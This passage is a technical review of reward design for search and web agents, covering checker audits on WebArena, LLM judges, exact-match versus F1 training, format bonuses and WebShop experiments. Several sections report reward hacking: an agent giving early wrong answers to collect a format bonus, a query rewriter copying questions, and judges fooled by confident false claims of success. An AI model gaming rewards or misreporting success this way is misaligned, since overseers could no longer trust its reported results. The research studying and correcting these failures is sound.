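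Gan, He and colleagues (2026) give a firmer estimate in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset of WebArena in four setups, and people reviewed every run that the automatic check marked as failed. Reviewers overturned 47 of the 468 failures, or 10%. For a reward, the share of successful runs that the check rejects is more relevant. If every run that the check accepted was a success, there were 239 successes across the four setups, and the check rejected 47 of them, or about one in five.

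These errors can also distort comparisons. In one setup, the automatic count of successes fell from 49 to 43 when the step limit was raised from 15 to 25. After human review, the counts were 58 and 57, so nearly all of the apparent decline came from errors in the automatic check.

Neither audit reviewed the accepted runs. There is less evidence on false acceptances, and it consists mostly of examples. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, 176 WebArena tasks require the answer to include a given text, and only 45 require an exact match. Like cover match, checking for included text handles hedged answers poorly.

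*WebArena Verified*, a 2025 re-audit of all 812 WebArena tasks, replaces this substring matching with comparisons suited to the type of data, such as dates or prices. It also checks the site's stored data on tasks that should change something. On the one agent tested, it reduced false rejections by about 11%. The documentation, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, also describes a false acceptance that the new version prevents. The original check can pass an agent that should retrieve data but stops after reaching the right page, because it looks only at the page reached. The new version requires the agent to state whether it retrieved data, changed something or only navigated.

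A check can also mark a run as successful because of changes that earlier activity left on the site. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of web agents, reports six such successes, but none among the 37 WebArena runs audited.

A more direct way to find false acceptances is to run the official checker on deliberately flawed solutions. *Veritas* (2026) used this method, among others, on six agent benchmarks and found that some checks were too strict and more were too lenient. The checker for one data-processing task compared only five totals, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". In the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the checkers for 36 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one piece removed. These counts don't measure how often agents pass with flawed work.

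A stricter grader can also be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had earned the reward during reinforcement learning on coding tasks but failed a larger set of tests. After a review signed off by a person, only 47.57% turned out to be wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid test inputs or resource limits. The classification took several rounds to settle, and an earlier version of the review's rules had put the share of wrong programs at 68.84%.

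### Language models as judges

Some web tasks have no stored answer or database to check. For these, an LLM judge, a language model that reads the task and a record of the attempt, can decide whether the agent succeeded. AgentRewardBench (2025) tested such judges on 1,302 web trajectories that experts had labelled. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: no judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts that each judge accepted were failures according to the experts. The human annotators agreed with one another 89.3% of the time.

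Rosset and colleagues built a judge called the Universal Verifier and tested it and two existing judges against human labels. The false positive rate, the share of failed runs that a judge accepts, was at least 45% for the WebVoyager judge and at least 22% for WebJudge. They report the Universal Verifier's rate as near zero in one place and as 1–8% in another. The WebVoyager judge had agreed with people in 85.3% of cases when its developers tested it on 300 tasks, so a good result on one set of runs may not hold on another.

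The Universal Verifier first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour cannot influence them. For each criterion, it then picks the most relevant screenshots and scores the evidence, giving the screenshots more weight than the agent's account. A separate pass checks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping cart. The verifier scores how well the agent carried out the task separately from whether a reasonable user would consider it done. An agent that finds the right product but hits a login wall can get full marks for execution and still fail on the outcome.

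A judge's false positives do more damage when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and the judge accepts all 20. With a false positive rate of 8%, the judge also accepts about 6 of the 80 failures, so about a quarter of the rewarded attempts are failures. At 22% it accepts about 18 failures, which make up nearly half of the rewarded attempts, and at 45% it accepts 36, or almost two thirds. A judge that works well for a strong agent can therefore be a poor source of rewards for a weak one at the start of training.

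### Why the two errors differ in training

A false rejection withholds the reward from a good attempt. If the check rejects every good attempt in a GRPO group, the model learns nothing from that group. If it rejects only some, the model mostly learns which phrasing the check accepts. For the question about the singer's birthplace, the reference is "McComb, Mississippi". Suppose that two of five attempts answer with the city and state, two answer "McComb" and one answers "Houston". Under EM, the first two get an advantage of +1.22 and the other three get −0.82. This penalises the good searches that led to "McComb", but the rewarded attempts probably contain similar searches, so the most consistent difference between the rewarded attempts and the "McComb" attempts is the wording of the answer. The model learns to add the state, and false rejections become rarer.

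The harm is greater when the check rejects something of substance. If a website check recognises only one of two valid ways to finish a task, training can make the agent abandon the other. If a reference answer is out of date, training rewards it and penalises the correct one.

False acceptances can become more common during training, because training rewards whatever produces them. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains a trick that the check always accepts. An audit of 200 attempts has an 82% chance of including no examples of the trick, while a training run of 100,000 attempts would contain about 100 even if the trick never became more common. An attempt that uses the trick gets a large advantage when the others in its group fail. Each update then makes the trick more likely, which produces more examples to reinforce. An audit done before training will therefore tend to understate the false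 acceptances that remain afterwards and overstate the false rejections.

This applies only to errors that the agent can influence. If a site is already in the required state when the attempt begins, the agent earns the reward whatever it does, which adds noise but doesn't favour any particular trick. EM is hard to exploit because the agent must produce the reference string, though it can still guess. An LLM judge that relies on the agent's closing message is easier to exploit, since a confident false claim of success may be enough.

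### Grading each step

Another response to unreliable outcome checks is to grade an agent's individual steps. In *WEB-SHEPHERD*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained a grader of the same name to do this for web agents, using about 40,000 pairs of better and worse actions. The grader turns the instruction into a short checklist of subgoals. At each step, it writes feedback on a proposed action and estimates the probability that each item is complete or in progress. The score is the average over the list, with completed items counting fully and items in progress counting half.

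Kim and colleagues tested Web-Shepherd and other graders by giving them an expert's action and four rejected alternatives at each step. The strictest measure counts a trajectory as correct only if the grader ranks the expert's action first at every step. On WebArena tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd got 85.0% of trajectories right, compared with 15.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o with the same kind of checklist. The WebArena sample was small, with 69 instances that were apparently single steps. Its trajectory percentages are all multiples of 5, which suggests there were only 20 trajectories. On three larger sets of tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web sessions, Web-Shepherd scored between 51.3% and 61.2%.

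Kim and colleagues also used Web-Shepherd's scores to choose actions for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. The agent completed 34.55% of the WebArena-Lite tasks, 10.9 percentage points more than when GPT-4o-mini graded the actions. This is good evidence that the scores help an agent choose between actions, but weaker evidence that they would make a safe reward, because the agent was not trained on them. Web-Shepherd is a learned model, and an agent trained against it could find actions that the model overrates. Nakano and colleagues suspected that this had happened with WebGPT's reward model.

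An agent can also take good steps and still fail. Gan and colleagues found failed runs in which the agent made substantial progress early on, then scrolled back and forth or left a form unfinished. A reward based only on steps would credit much of that work, so it must be paired with a reliable check of the outcome.

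## Training experiments with question-answering rewards

Researchers can count a reward's errors by auditing it, but they have to train an agent with it to learn how much those errors matter. In the most informative experiments, they train the same model several times, changing the reward or one other part of the training setup, and test the resulting agents on the same questions.

### What exact match alone can teach

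Search-R1 is the main evidence that exact match (EM) is enough to train a useful search agent. Jin and colleagues trained models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with 3 billion (3B) or 7 billion (7B) parameters, on merged questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google. The only reward was 1 for a matching answer, so agents earned nothing for searching, finding a useful passage or placing their markers correctly. The researchers then measured EM on seven question sets, five of which were new to the agents.

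The main comparison is with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches once, using the question as the query, and gives the passages to an untrained model. At 7B, RAG averaged 0.304 and the trained agent 0.431, a reported relative gain of 41%. At 3B, the averages were 0.270 and 0.325, a gain of 20%. The 7B agent's gain over RAG was small on trivia questions (0.585 to 0.638 on TriviaQA) and much larger on questions that need several facts (0.058 to 0.196 on MuSiQue).

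Some of the gain over RAG may come from wording rather than better searching, because the untrained RAG model never learned to write the short answers that EM accepts. A fairer baseline is a 7B model that Jin and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions but without a search engine. It averaged 0.276. Since this model could also learn the expected answer format, most of the remaining gap of 0.155 probably comes from searching.

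The two headline figures also come from the version of each model that gained more. The researchers trained base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruct models, which were further trained to follow instructions. At 7B, the base model gained 41% and the instruct model 27%. At 3B, the instruct model gained 20% and the base model 12%. With GRPO in place of PPO, the 7B base model reached only 0.350, a gain of 15%. Xu and colleagues could not fully match the published scores when they repeated the training, getting 0.403 at 7B and 0.289 at 3B, and report that others had the same difficulty. All of these averages are still above RAG's, so EM training works, but the size of the gain depends a good deal on the set-up.

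*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows how much of the reward an agent can earn from what it already knows, its parametric memory. The researchers trained a 7B model with a search engine that returned random passages. The agent soon stopped searching but still averaged an EM score of 0.241, compared with 0.430 for an agent trained with the best engine. On TriviaQA it scored 0.494 without one useful passage. A model that doesn't search at all can therefore get more than half of a good search agent's EM score, and EM gives the same reward for a remembered answer as for one the agent looked up.

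The follow-up also found that an outcome reward did a poor job of teaching one 7B model, specialised in reasoning, to search, because the model rarely tried to. It was slow to produce valid search calls. Its final score with PPO was 0.344, against 0.434 for the general-purpose model. Its GRPO run collapsed and ended at 0.100.

### Adding a format or retrieval bonus

Models that can't yet call the search engine properly might learn faster if the reward also covered format. In the follow-up, Jin and colleagues tested a rule with a format weight λ:

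| | Correct format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong answer | λ | 0 |

Training used a λ of 0.2 for the 3B and 14B models and 0.4 for the 7B model. If λ were above 0.5, a well-formatted wrong answer would receive a higher reward than a badly formatted right one.

The bonus helped most where the model was weakest. It raised the 3B base model's score from 0.303 to 0.389 with PPO and from 0.312 to 0.382 with GRPO. The 7B base model improved from 0.350 to 0.420 with GRPO but only from 0.431 to 0.434 with PPO. Scores rose in five of six comparisons with base models but only three of six with instruct models, which could already follow the format, so Jin and colleagues overstate the improvement when they call it consistent. In further PPO runs on the 7B base model, weighting the bonus too heavily lowered final accuracy.

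Under GRPO, this bonus affects training only while some attempts in a group still break the format. When every attempt in the group is well formatted, right answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn λ. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation then gives the same advantages as plain EM, whatever λ is.

A second bonus, for retrieval, did not help. It added 0.1 when the answer was wrong but the retrieved text contained the reference answer. With PPO, average EM fell from 0.389 to 0.340 for the 3B model and from 0.434 to 0.419 for the 7B model. With GRPO, it rose by 0.003 at 3B and fell by 0.010 at 7B. Larger bonuses did more harm. Jin and colleagues suggest that EM already rewards good queries indirectly, because an agent that finds the evidence is more likely to answer correctly. Another weakness is that the bonus raises the reward for an agent that finds the right passage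 and then misreads it, which narrows the difference in reward between using evidence well and using it badly.

### Exact match against F1

Unlike EM, token F1 can distinguish a nearly right answer from a completely wrong one, so it might be a better training signal. Xu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5 models with PPO on the Search-R1 questions, changing only the reward, and scoring every agent by both measures.

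| Reward used in training | EM at 7B | F1 at 7B | EM at 3B | F1 at 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Agents trained on F1 did worse than those trained on exact match (EM), even when evaluated by F1. Their training collapsed as they stopped giving answers. Adding small penalties for not answering or not searching prevented this. The training score fell whenever the share of answered questions fell, so the agents were not earning reward by leaving questions unanswered.

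It is less clear why the agents stopped answering. Xu and colleagues attribute this to missing and wrong answers both earning 0. But the same is true under EM, which gives 0 to more answers than F1 does, and training with EM was more stable. Scoring missing and wrong answers equally may be necessary for this kind of collapse, but it can't be the whole cause. The success of the penalties doesn't settle the question, since a penalty for not answering would discourage that behavior whatever its cause.

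The table also doesn't show that F1 is the better reward once an agent keeps answering. The EM agents were trained without penalties, so the last row differs from the first in both the reward and the penalties. At 7B, the F1 agent with penalties scores only 0.007 higher in EM, and it does worse on two of the seven question sets. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. Search-R1's prompt requires the model to reason before every action, and when Xu and colleagues dropped that requirement, average EM at 7B rose from 0.403 to 0.422.

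In the run with the original instructions, the model also began to fill its output with short or empty reasoning blocks, and eventually could no longer search or answer properly. Shortly before the collapse, attempts with more blocks tended to earn more reward (a correlation of 0.43, against −0.05 in a stable run). Xu and colleagues suspect that training reinforced the blocks because they happened to accompany right answers. This is plausible because an outcome reward gives every token in a successful attempt some of the credit, but the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

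Agents trained on F1 gave longer answers than those trained on EM, as expected from a formula that can favour answers listing several candidates. Over the first 250 steps, before the instability set in, answers averaged 2.85 in length under F1 and 2.42 under EM, a difference of about 18%, and the 90th-percentile length was 4 under F1 and 3 under EM. The lengths alone don't show whether the agents were hedging, because an extra word could be a second guess, or it could be a middle name or the state after a city, which lowers the F1 score only slightly but reduces the EM score to zero.

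### Questions whose evidence was missing

The agent trained with random passages had to rely on memory. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that something similar happens in ordinary training. Most of these studies use the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which lacks 295,331 of the passages that the makers of three multi-step question sets had marked as evidence for the answers. Of the 9,000 questions that Zhao and colleagues had drawn for training, 3,321 were missing some of their evidence.

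No attempt could have found the full evidence for these 3,321 questions, but an agent trained with EM alone answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once, including 831 that it answered correctly on every attempt. Under GRPO, a group of attempts has no effect on the policy if all of them succeed or all of them fail, which rules out the 831 all-correct groups and the 1,624 all-wrong ones. The questions could therefore do harm only through the other 866 groups, nearly 10% of the training set, in which the reward favored some attempts over others.

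Suppose an agent attempts such a question five times. Each time it searches, finds nothing relevant and guesses, and two of the guesses are right. The update makes the queries in the two lucky attempts more likely, though those queries were no better than the others. It also makes guessing after a failed search more likely.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that most of these right answers came from parametric memory. That is likely, but the counts don't prove it. A passage not marked as evidence may also state the answer, and a model can guess correctly half the time on a question such as which of two people was born first. Three other training methods produced 698 to 890 mixed groups on the same questions, so the problem does not depend on one algorithm.

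The researchers then added the missing passages to the corpus and retrained all the agents. The agents trained on the repaired corpus scored 2 to 6 EM points higher (out of 100) when tested under identical conditions. When the researchers instead removed the 3,321 questions from training, scores differed between the two corpora by only 0.2 to 1.0 points, and not always in favour of the repaired one. This is good evidence that the missing passages caused the gap.

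This result is weaker evidence that lucky guesses caused the damage, because the repair also made 3,321 bad questions usable. On the repaired corpus, the agent trained with EM alone scored 49.5 with all 9,000 questions and 46.1 without those 3,321. The extra questions therefore added about 3.4 points, which could account for much of the gain. To isolate the effect of the guesses, one would have to replace the faulty questions with an equal number of sound ones and leave the corpus unchanged.

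The faulty corpus also changed how methods ranked. Training with EM alone ranked first of four methods on the repaired corpus but third on the original, where the scores were closer together. Many published comparisons of search agents use the original corpus.

### Outcome reward against step-level credit

An outcome reward gives every action in an attempt the same credit, and many researchers have proposed methods meant to improve on this. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt three such methods in the same software as plain exact-match training and ran all four on the same questions.

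GiGPO finds similar states reached in different attempts at a question and compares the actions the agent took from them. IGPO scores each search by how much it raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Tree-GRPO generates several continuations from intermediate points in an attempt and compares them. None of the three methods requires a person to grade the steps.

The table gives average EM on five question sets. "Native" means the tool-call format the model's developers already trained it to use, and "tags" means Search-R1's markers.

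| Model and format | EM only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, native | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct, native | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct, tags | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, tags | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

EM alone came first in three of the five settings, but two of those leads were under one point and could easily reverse if the training were repeated. It trailed by 1.7 and 3.0 points in the other two. EM alone and GiGPO both average 44.4 across the five settings. These results suggest that the step-level methods brought no reliable gain for their extra complexity, but they don't show that outcome rewards are better.

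The format of the tool calls affected scores more than the choice of method. Under EM alone, Qwen3-8B scored 7.1 points higher with its native format than with tags, while the best and worst methods in its native format were 4.9 points apart. When a new method also changes the prompt or tool format, that change may explain its improvement. Results also depend on which saved copy of the model researchers test, because most runs peaked in the first half of training and then got worse.

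The step-level scores changed how the agents searched. GiGPO discounts later rewards, which favours short attempts, and its Qwen3-8B agent averaged 1.7 searches per question. IGPO adds a score for every search, and when the final answer is wrong, the agent learns only from those scores. The IGPO agent averaged 3.0 of the four searches allowed, and 40% of the documents it retrieved repeated earlier ones. The agent trained on EM alone averaged 2.0 searches, with 4% repeated documents. Training did not cause all of the IGPO agent's repetition, because the untrained model repeated 36% of documents when asked to continue from the same points. IGPO also depends on the model's own probabilities being informative. With the Qwen2.5 base model they apparently were not, and that agent settled on one search per question.

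### When a bonus is easier to earn than the answer

*QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an added reward displaced the goal more directly than in IGPO, where the extra searches were a side effect. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, were training an agent to answer difficult medical questions in Chinese that can take dozens of searches. Their first reward added a score for correct format to the score for a correct answer, and the agent received the format score even when its answer was wrong.

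The format score rose steadily during training while correctness went up and down without improving. Lin and colleagues report that the model learned to give an answer before it ran out of room, even a wrong one, because a finished answer earned the format score. This is reward hacking, since the agent earned more reward through behaviour that its designers did not want. Lin and colleagues show the result as curves from one run of each reward, without giving numerical values, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

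They also remark that it happened even though format made up only a small part of the total reward. GRPO's normalisation probably helps to explain this, because it can cancel the size of a bonus, as it can with a penalty for wrong answers. If all eight attempts at a hard question are wrong and four of them earn a format bonus, those four get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1, however small the bonus is. The bonus is then the only signal from that group, which happens more often with harder questions.

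Xu and colleagues had success with nearly the same incentive. Deducting 0.1 for a missing answer differs from adding 0.1 for any answer, right or wrong, only by a constant, which the baseline removes. Their agents answered short questions after one or two searches, so encouraging them to answer did little harm and stopped them from leaving questions unanswered. An agent that may need thirty searches loses much more by answering early, so such a bonus is less safe for it.

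A model can also settle on a safe action instead of learning the better one its designers wanted. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to rewrite a question into a better search query. The reward was NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results, and it did not depend on any answer. When the researchers reproduced earlier methods, the models tended to copy the question unchanged.

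Copying the original question was hard to beat. On HotpotQA, it scored 0.663, compared with 0.637 for rewrites by the untrained 4-billion-parameter model and 0.430 for rewrites by a model twice that size. Wang and colleagues suggest that many retrievers were trained on these question sets, so even a sensible change of wording can lower the score.

They tried two remedies on HotpotQA:

| Training condition | NDCG@10 | Queries changed |
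|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows leaving the query unchanged | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt that urges new wording | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| The same, with a penalty for copying | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The copying is at most a mild case of reward hacking, which is what Wang and colleagues call it. The first prompt told the model to keep the query if it could find nothing better, and a copied query earns its reward by retrieving the right documents. The second row shows that better rewrites exist, and the copying kept the model from finding them. Nearly all of the improvement came from the new prompt. The penalty, which the paper gives as 0.02 in one place and 0.05 in another, led the model to change a few more queries and slightly lowered the score, presumably because some questions were already good queries. It applies only to exact copies, so a model could avoid it by changing one word.

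### Bonuses that depend on a correct answer

Lin and colleagues solved their problem by rewarding correct format only when the answer was right. A right answer earns 1.0 in the correct format and 0.8 otherwise, and a wrong answer always earns 0. With this rule, correctness and format improved together. Eight wrong answers in a group now all receive the same reward, so the group doesn't update the model.

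If the format bonus is given only for correct answers, the agent learns nothing until it sometimes succeeds. Lin and colleagues could still use this reward because their model had already learned from recorded searches and they had removed questions that were too hard. The follow-up to Search-R1 included a 3B base model that couldn't yet call the search engine, which is why an unconditional format bonus helped it so much. The two results are compatible because an unconditional bonus can get a weak model started, but becomes a problem when the model has mastered the format and still fails most questions.

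Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, applied the same idea to search effort. Their search engine was sensitive to wording, so an agent often had to rephrase a query many times, and they wanted to reward persistence without rewarding pointless searches. An LLM judge gives the answer one of five grades, y, from 0 to 1, and the main part of the reward is

$$R = 0.9\,y\,\bigl(1 + \min(0.005\,N,\ 0.15)\bigr)$$

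where N is the number of tool calls. A wrong answer earns nothing however long the agent searched. A fully correct answer earns 0.918 after 4 calls and 1.035 after 30, at which point the bonus stops growing. The bonus is too small to reverse two grades, since a fully correct answer without any calls earns 0.9 and the next grade down earns at most 0.776. Separate penalties apply to bad format and repeated text.

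This gate prevents one way of exploiting the bonus but leaves another. If every answer in a group is fully correct, half of them after 10 calls and half after 30, the rewards are 0.945 and 1.035. Nong and colleagues also divide by the group's standard deviation, so this small difference produces advantages of −1 and +1, the same as wrong and right answers would receive in an evenly split group. On questions that the agent has mastered, training therefore pushes it to make more calls than it needs, up to 30.

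The reported results can't show whether this happened. Tool calls rose during training before levelling off, and in tests the agent averaged 54.9 calls, well past the point where the bonus ends. A version trained with the same bonus but without the removal of old search results from the context averaged 29.5, so the bonus was not the only influence on the number of calls. The full system raised accuracy from 0.511 to 0.598 on one of its three benchmarks, but Nong and colleagues never trained a version without the bonus or without the gate, and the evidence for gating comes from the medical agent instead.

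### Credit for finding evidence

The retrieval bonus in the Search-R1 follow-up failed, and the three step-level methods brought no reliable gain. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* by using better information about the steps. They built 14,000 training questions from Wikipedia facts and recorded which passages support each part of the answer.

One question used by Huang and colleagues asks which dynasty the father of the monarch who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. It has three parts: who the monarch was, who his father was, and the father's dynasty. In one attempt, a search found passages for the first and third parts but nothing that linked father and son. A simple coverage score gives this attempt two thirds. A stricter version gives it one third, because the third part earns no credit until the agent has found the second. Huang and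 colleagues also tried the string match from the earlier bonus, which checks only whether the reference answer appears in the retrieved text. In all three versions, a search earns credit only for what it adds, so finding the same passage again earns nothing.

They compared two ways of using these scores. One adds up to 0.25 to the reward for the whole attempt, so that every token shares in it. The other leaves the outcome reward alone and adjusts the advantage only for the words of the query that found the evidence. Using GRPO and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they measured average F1 (out of 100) on seven question sets:

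| Training signal | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 51.25 |
| Coverage, added to the whole attempt | 52.64 |
| Strict coverage, added to the whole attempt | 52.82 |
| Strict coverage, credited to the query | 52.96 |
| Coverage, credited to the query | 54.34 |

The best version gained 3.1 points overall and 4.8 on questions that need several facts. A control experiment supports the idea that credit must go to the right search. When the researchers shuffled the coverage credits among different attempts at the same question, the score fell to 52.22. Shuffling the string-match credits lowered the score by 3.1 points to 50.39, below that of the agent with no retrieval credit. About a third of the gain from coverage remained after shuffling, so matching credit to the right search is not the only reason coverage helped.

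Coverage credit, which tells the model which searches were useful, helps even in groups where some attempts succeed and others fail. Restricting it to groups where every answer earns the same reward, so that the outcome reward provides no training signal, removed most of the gain and lowered performance by 2.27 points. Leaving it out of those groups lowered it by only 0.32 points.

This credit is not gated, so an agent can earn it and still answer wrongly. There is no sign that the agent exploited this. On 1,200 separate questions, the average number of searches rose only from 2.45 to 2.55, while the share of the evidence found rose from 27.5% to 32.0%. The likely reason is that an agent can produce a well-formed wrong answer at any time, but to earn this credit it has to do something useful, which is to write a query that retrieves a marked passage.

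The agent trained with coverage credit found more evidence but did not get better at using it. On questions where both agents had found the same share of the evidence, it did not consistently score higher. The results come from one small model and one retriever, and Huang and colleagues consulted the seven question sets while developing the method, which may have inflated the final scores. The method also needs questions with marked evidence, which most training sets for search agents lack.

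## Training experiments in simulated shops and websites

In a simulated shop or website, the reward depends on what the agent did and often includes partial credit, whereas a question-answering reward depends only on the text of the final answer. Training can therefore change how long an agent browses before buying, as it did in the first reinforcement-learning experiment in WebShop.

### Higher scores without more successes

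Yao and colleagues built their 2022 agent from two language models that are tiny by current standards. One wrote search queries and the other chose which button to click. Both first learned by imitation, from 1,012 recordings of people shopping. Reinforcement learning then adjusted only the button-clicking model, which also learned to pick among ten queries that the other model proposed. The reward was WebShop's partial-credit formula. The results are for 500 test instructions:

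| | Imitation only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 59.9 | 62.4 | 82.1 |
| Success rate | 29.1% | 28.7% | 59.6% |
| Score for options | 45.2 | 38.9 | 73.9 |
| Steps per attempt | 9.4 | 4.8 | 11.3 |

The task score is 100 times the average reward, so the two measures together give the average reward of the attempts that fell short of full success. That average rose from 0.43 to 0.47, which accounts for the whole gain in score. The agent did better on attributes, product type and price, and worse on options such as size and colour. It also opened fewer products and ran fewer searches, and Yao and colleagues describe it as more "greedy" and less "exploratory".

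The partial-credit formula favours this behaviour whenever further searching might fail. Choosing an option takes an extra click, and the shortest purchase (search, open a product, buy) includes no options. The discount factor in the training objective may also have contributed. If it is below 1, each extra step before a purchase lowers the purchase's value.

Yao and colleagues wrote a program that had access to the hidden reward and tried every product in the search results with every combination of options. Using one query from the imitation-trained model, it found a purchase with full reward for 84.2% of the instructions. In most of the agent's failures, then, the agent could have found a full-reward product by looking further through the results of a single search.

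The fall in success from 29.1% to 28.7% is too small to mean anything, since the success rate had a standard deviation of 2.42 points across three imitation runs. The rise in score is also uncertain. The score's standard deviation was 1.94, and if the reinforcement-learning runs varied as much, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 1.6, against a gain of 2.5. The attempts also became half as long, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Always using the imitation agent's top query, instead of a random one of its top five, raised its score from 60.6 to 62.0 and its success rate from 29.0% to 30.8% without any reinforcement learning.

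Yao and colleagues also ran the agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites, with 100 instructions and no further training. Their software let the agents search and open products but blocked purchases.

| | Score | Success rate | Attributes | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, imitation only | 61.5 | 27% | 60.7 | 53.7 |
| Amazon, with reinforcement learning | 65.9 | 25% | 71.6 | 47.0 |
| eBay, imitation only | 58.2 | 21% | 60.2 | 52.3 |
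| eBay, with reinforcement learning | 62.3 | 21% | 69.1 | 39.5 |

The drop on Amazon is two purchases, which is well within chance. The shift from options to attributes appears on both sites, so the agents' behavior carried over from the simulator. But the results from the two sites and the simulator don't independently confirm the effect of training, because the same trained agents were used in all three.

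### How far language-model agents have come

Newer agents use one language model for everything, and reinforcement learning clearly raises their success rate. In *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025), which introduced Alibaba's ROLL training software, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's success rate on WebShop rose from 37% to over 85%, while its average number of actions fell from over 7 to about 4.

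Most of the recent papers use WebShop to compare training algorithms. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-397B, a very large model, succeeded on only 17.2% of tasks without WebShop training. *TAPO* (2026) adds a new training objective to GRPO and to GiGPO, which compares actions taken from similar states. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (MCGPO, 2026) is among the latest of these papers.

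| Agent | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | – | 17.2% |
| 1.5B model, GRPO | 75.8 | 56.8% |
| 1.5B model, GRPO with TAPO | 81.2 | 66.2% |
| 1.5B model, MCGPO | – | 79.4% |
| 7B model, GRPO | – | 66.1% |
| 7B model, GiGPO with TAPO | – | 77.9% |
| 7B model, ROLL | – | over 85% |

The rows come from different papers with different training set-ups, so small gaps between them are weak evidence of which algorithm is best. The 1.5B GRPO agent's success rate also has a reported spread of ±3.8 points. MCGPO's average lead over the next-best method was only 1.09 points at 1.5B and 0.47 at 7B, although at 1.5B it was ahead in all three pairs of runs.

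TAPO raised the 1.5B agent's success rate from 56.8% to 66.2%, while the average reward of the remaining attempts stayed at 0.44. Unlike the gains of 2022, nearly all of this improvement came from more purchases that met every requirement. Score and success rate can still rank agents differently. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026), one GRPO agent scored 79.8 with a success rate of 63.3%, while a variant of it scored only 77.8 but had a success rate of 66.4%.

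Both measures describe test performance and don't show which rule computed the reward in training. An agent trained with no reward for imperfect purchases would still get a partial-credit score when tested. These tables therefore can't show whether partial or all-or-nothing rewards produce the best agents.

### Efficiency or less checking

The ROLL team interprets the drop from seven actions to four as a gain in efficiency. This is mostly right for the requirements that WebShop measures. A purchase with one option takes at least four actions (search, open a product, click the option, buy), and a full reward requires the right option. Success more than doubled as the attempts got shorter. In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, success did not rise and the option score fell, which suggests that the agent shopped less carefully.

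A four-action purchase leaves no room for opening the description page or comparing a second product, as a careful shopper might. If an agent asked for a waterproof shoe buys one titled "rain shoe" without checking the description, it gets full reward whenever the hidden attribute list includes "waterproof". Skipping the check saves time in a shop where such guesses are usually right, but an agent trained there may not check in a shop where they aren't.

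Measuring which kinds of action disappeared would help to tell the two explanations apart. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), which addresses trained agents' tendency to repeat themselves, reports the rates of invalid and repeated actions alongside the length of attempts. If attempts became shorter because the agent took fewer of these actions, it has lost nothing useful. It would also help to test what the agent does when the first plausible product is wrong. An efficient agent would keep looking, while one that had stopped checking would buy it. WebShop has plenty of hard searches for this test. When Yao and colleagues used the instruction itself as the query, the target product was missing from the top 50 results more than half the time.

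It also helps to separate the successful attempts from the failed ones, which the ShopSimulator team did for their own agents.

### Partial credit against a stricter rule

*ShopSimulator* has about 1.3 million products from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The experiments use a smaller catalogue with about 120 similar products in each of the narrowest categories, so the agent has to tell close alternatives apart. In half of the settings, a language model plays a customer who starts with a vague request and reveals details only when asked. Some tasks include a customer profile with information such as preferred brands and shoe size. GPT-5 did best among the models tested without training, fully succeeding on 32.7% of tasks on average and 40.8% in the simplest setting.

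The researchers compared two rewards. The additive one follows WebShop's formula. The strict one multiplies the parts, so that one bad part lowers the whole reward:

$$r_{\text{strict}} = r_{\text{type}}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{att}}}{N_{\text{att}}}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{opt}}}{N_{\text{opt}}}\cdot n_{\text{price}}$$

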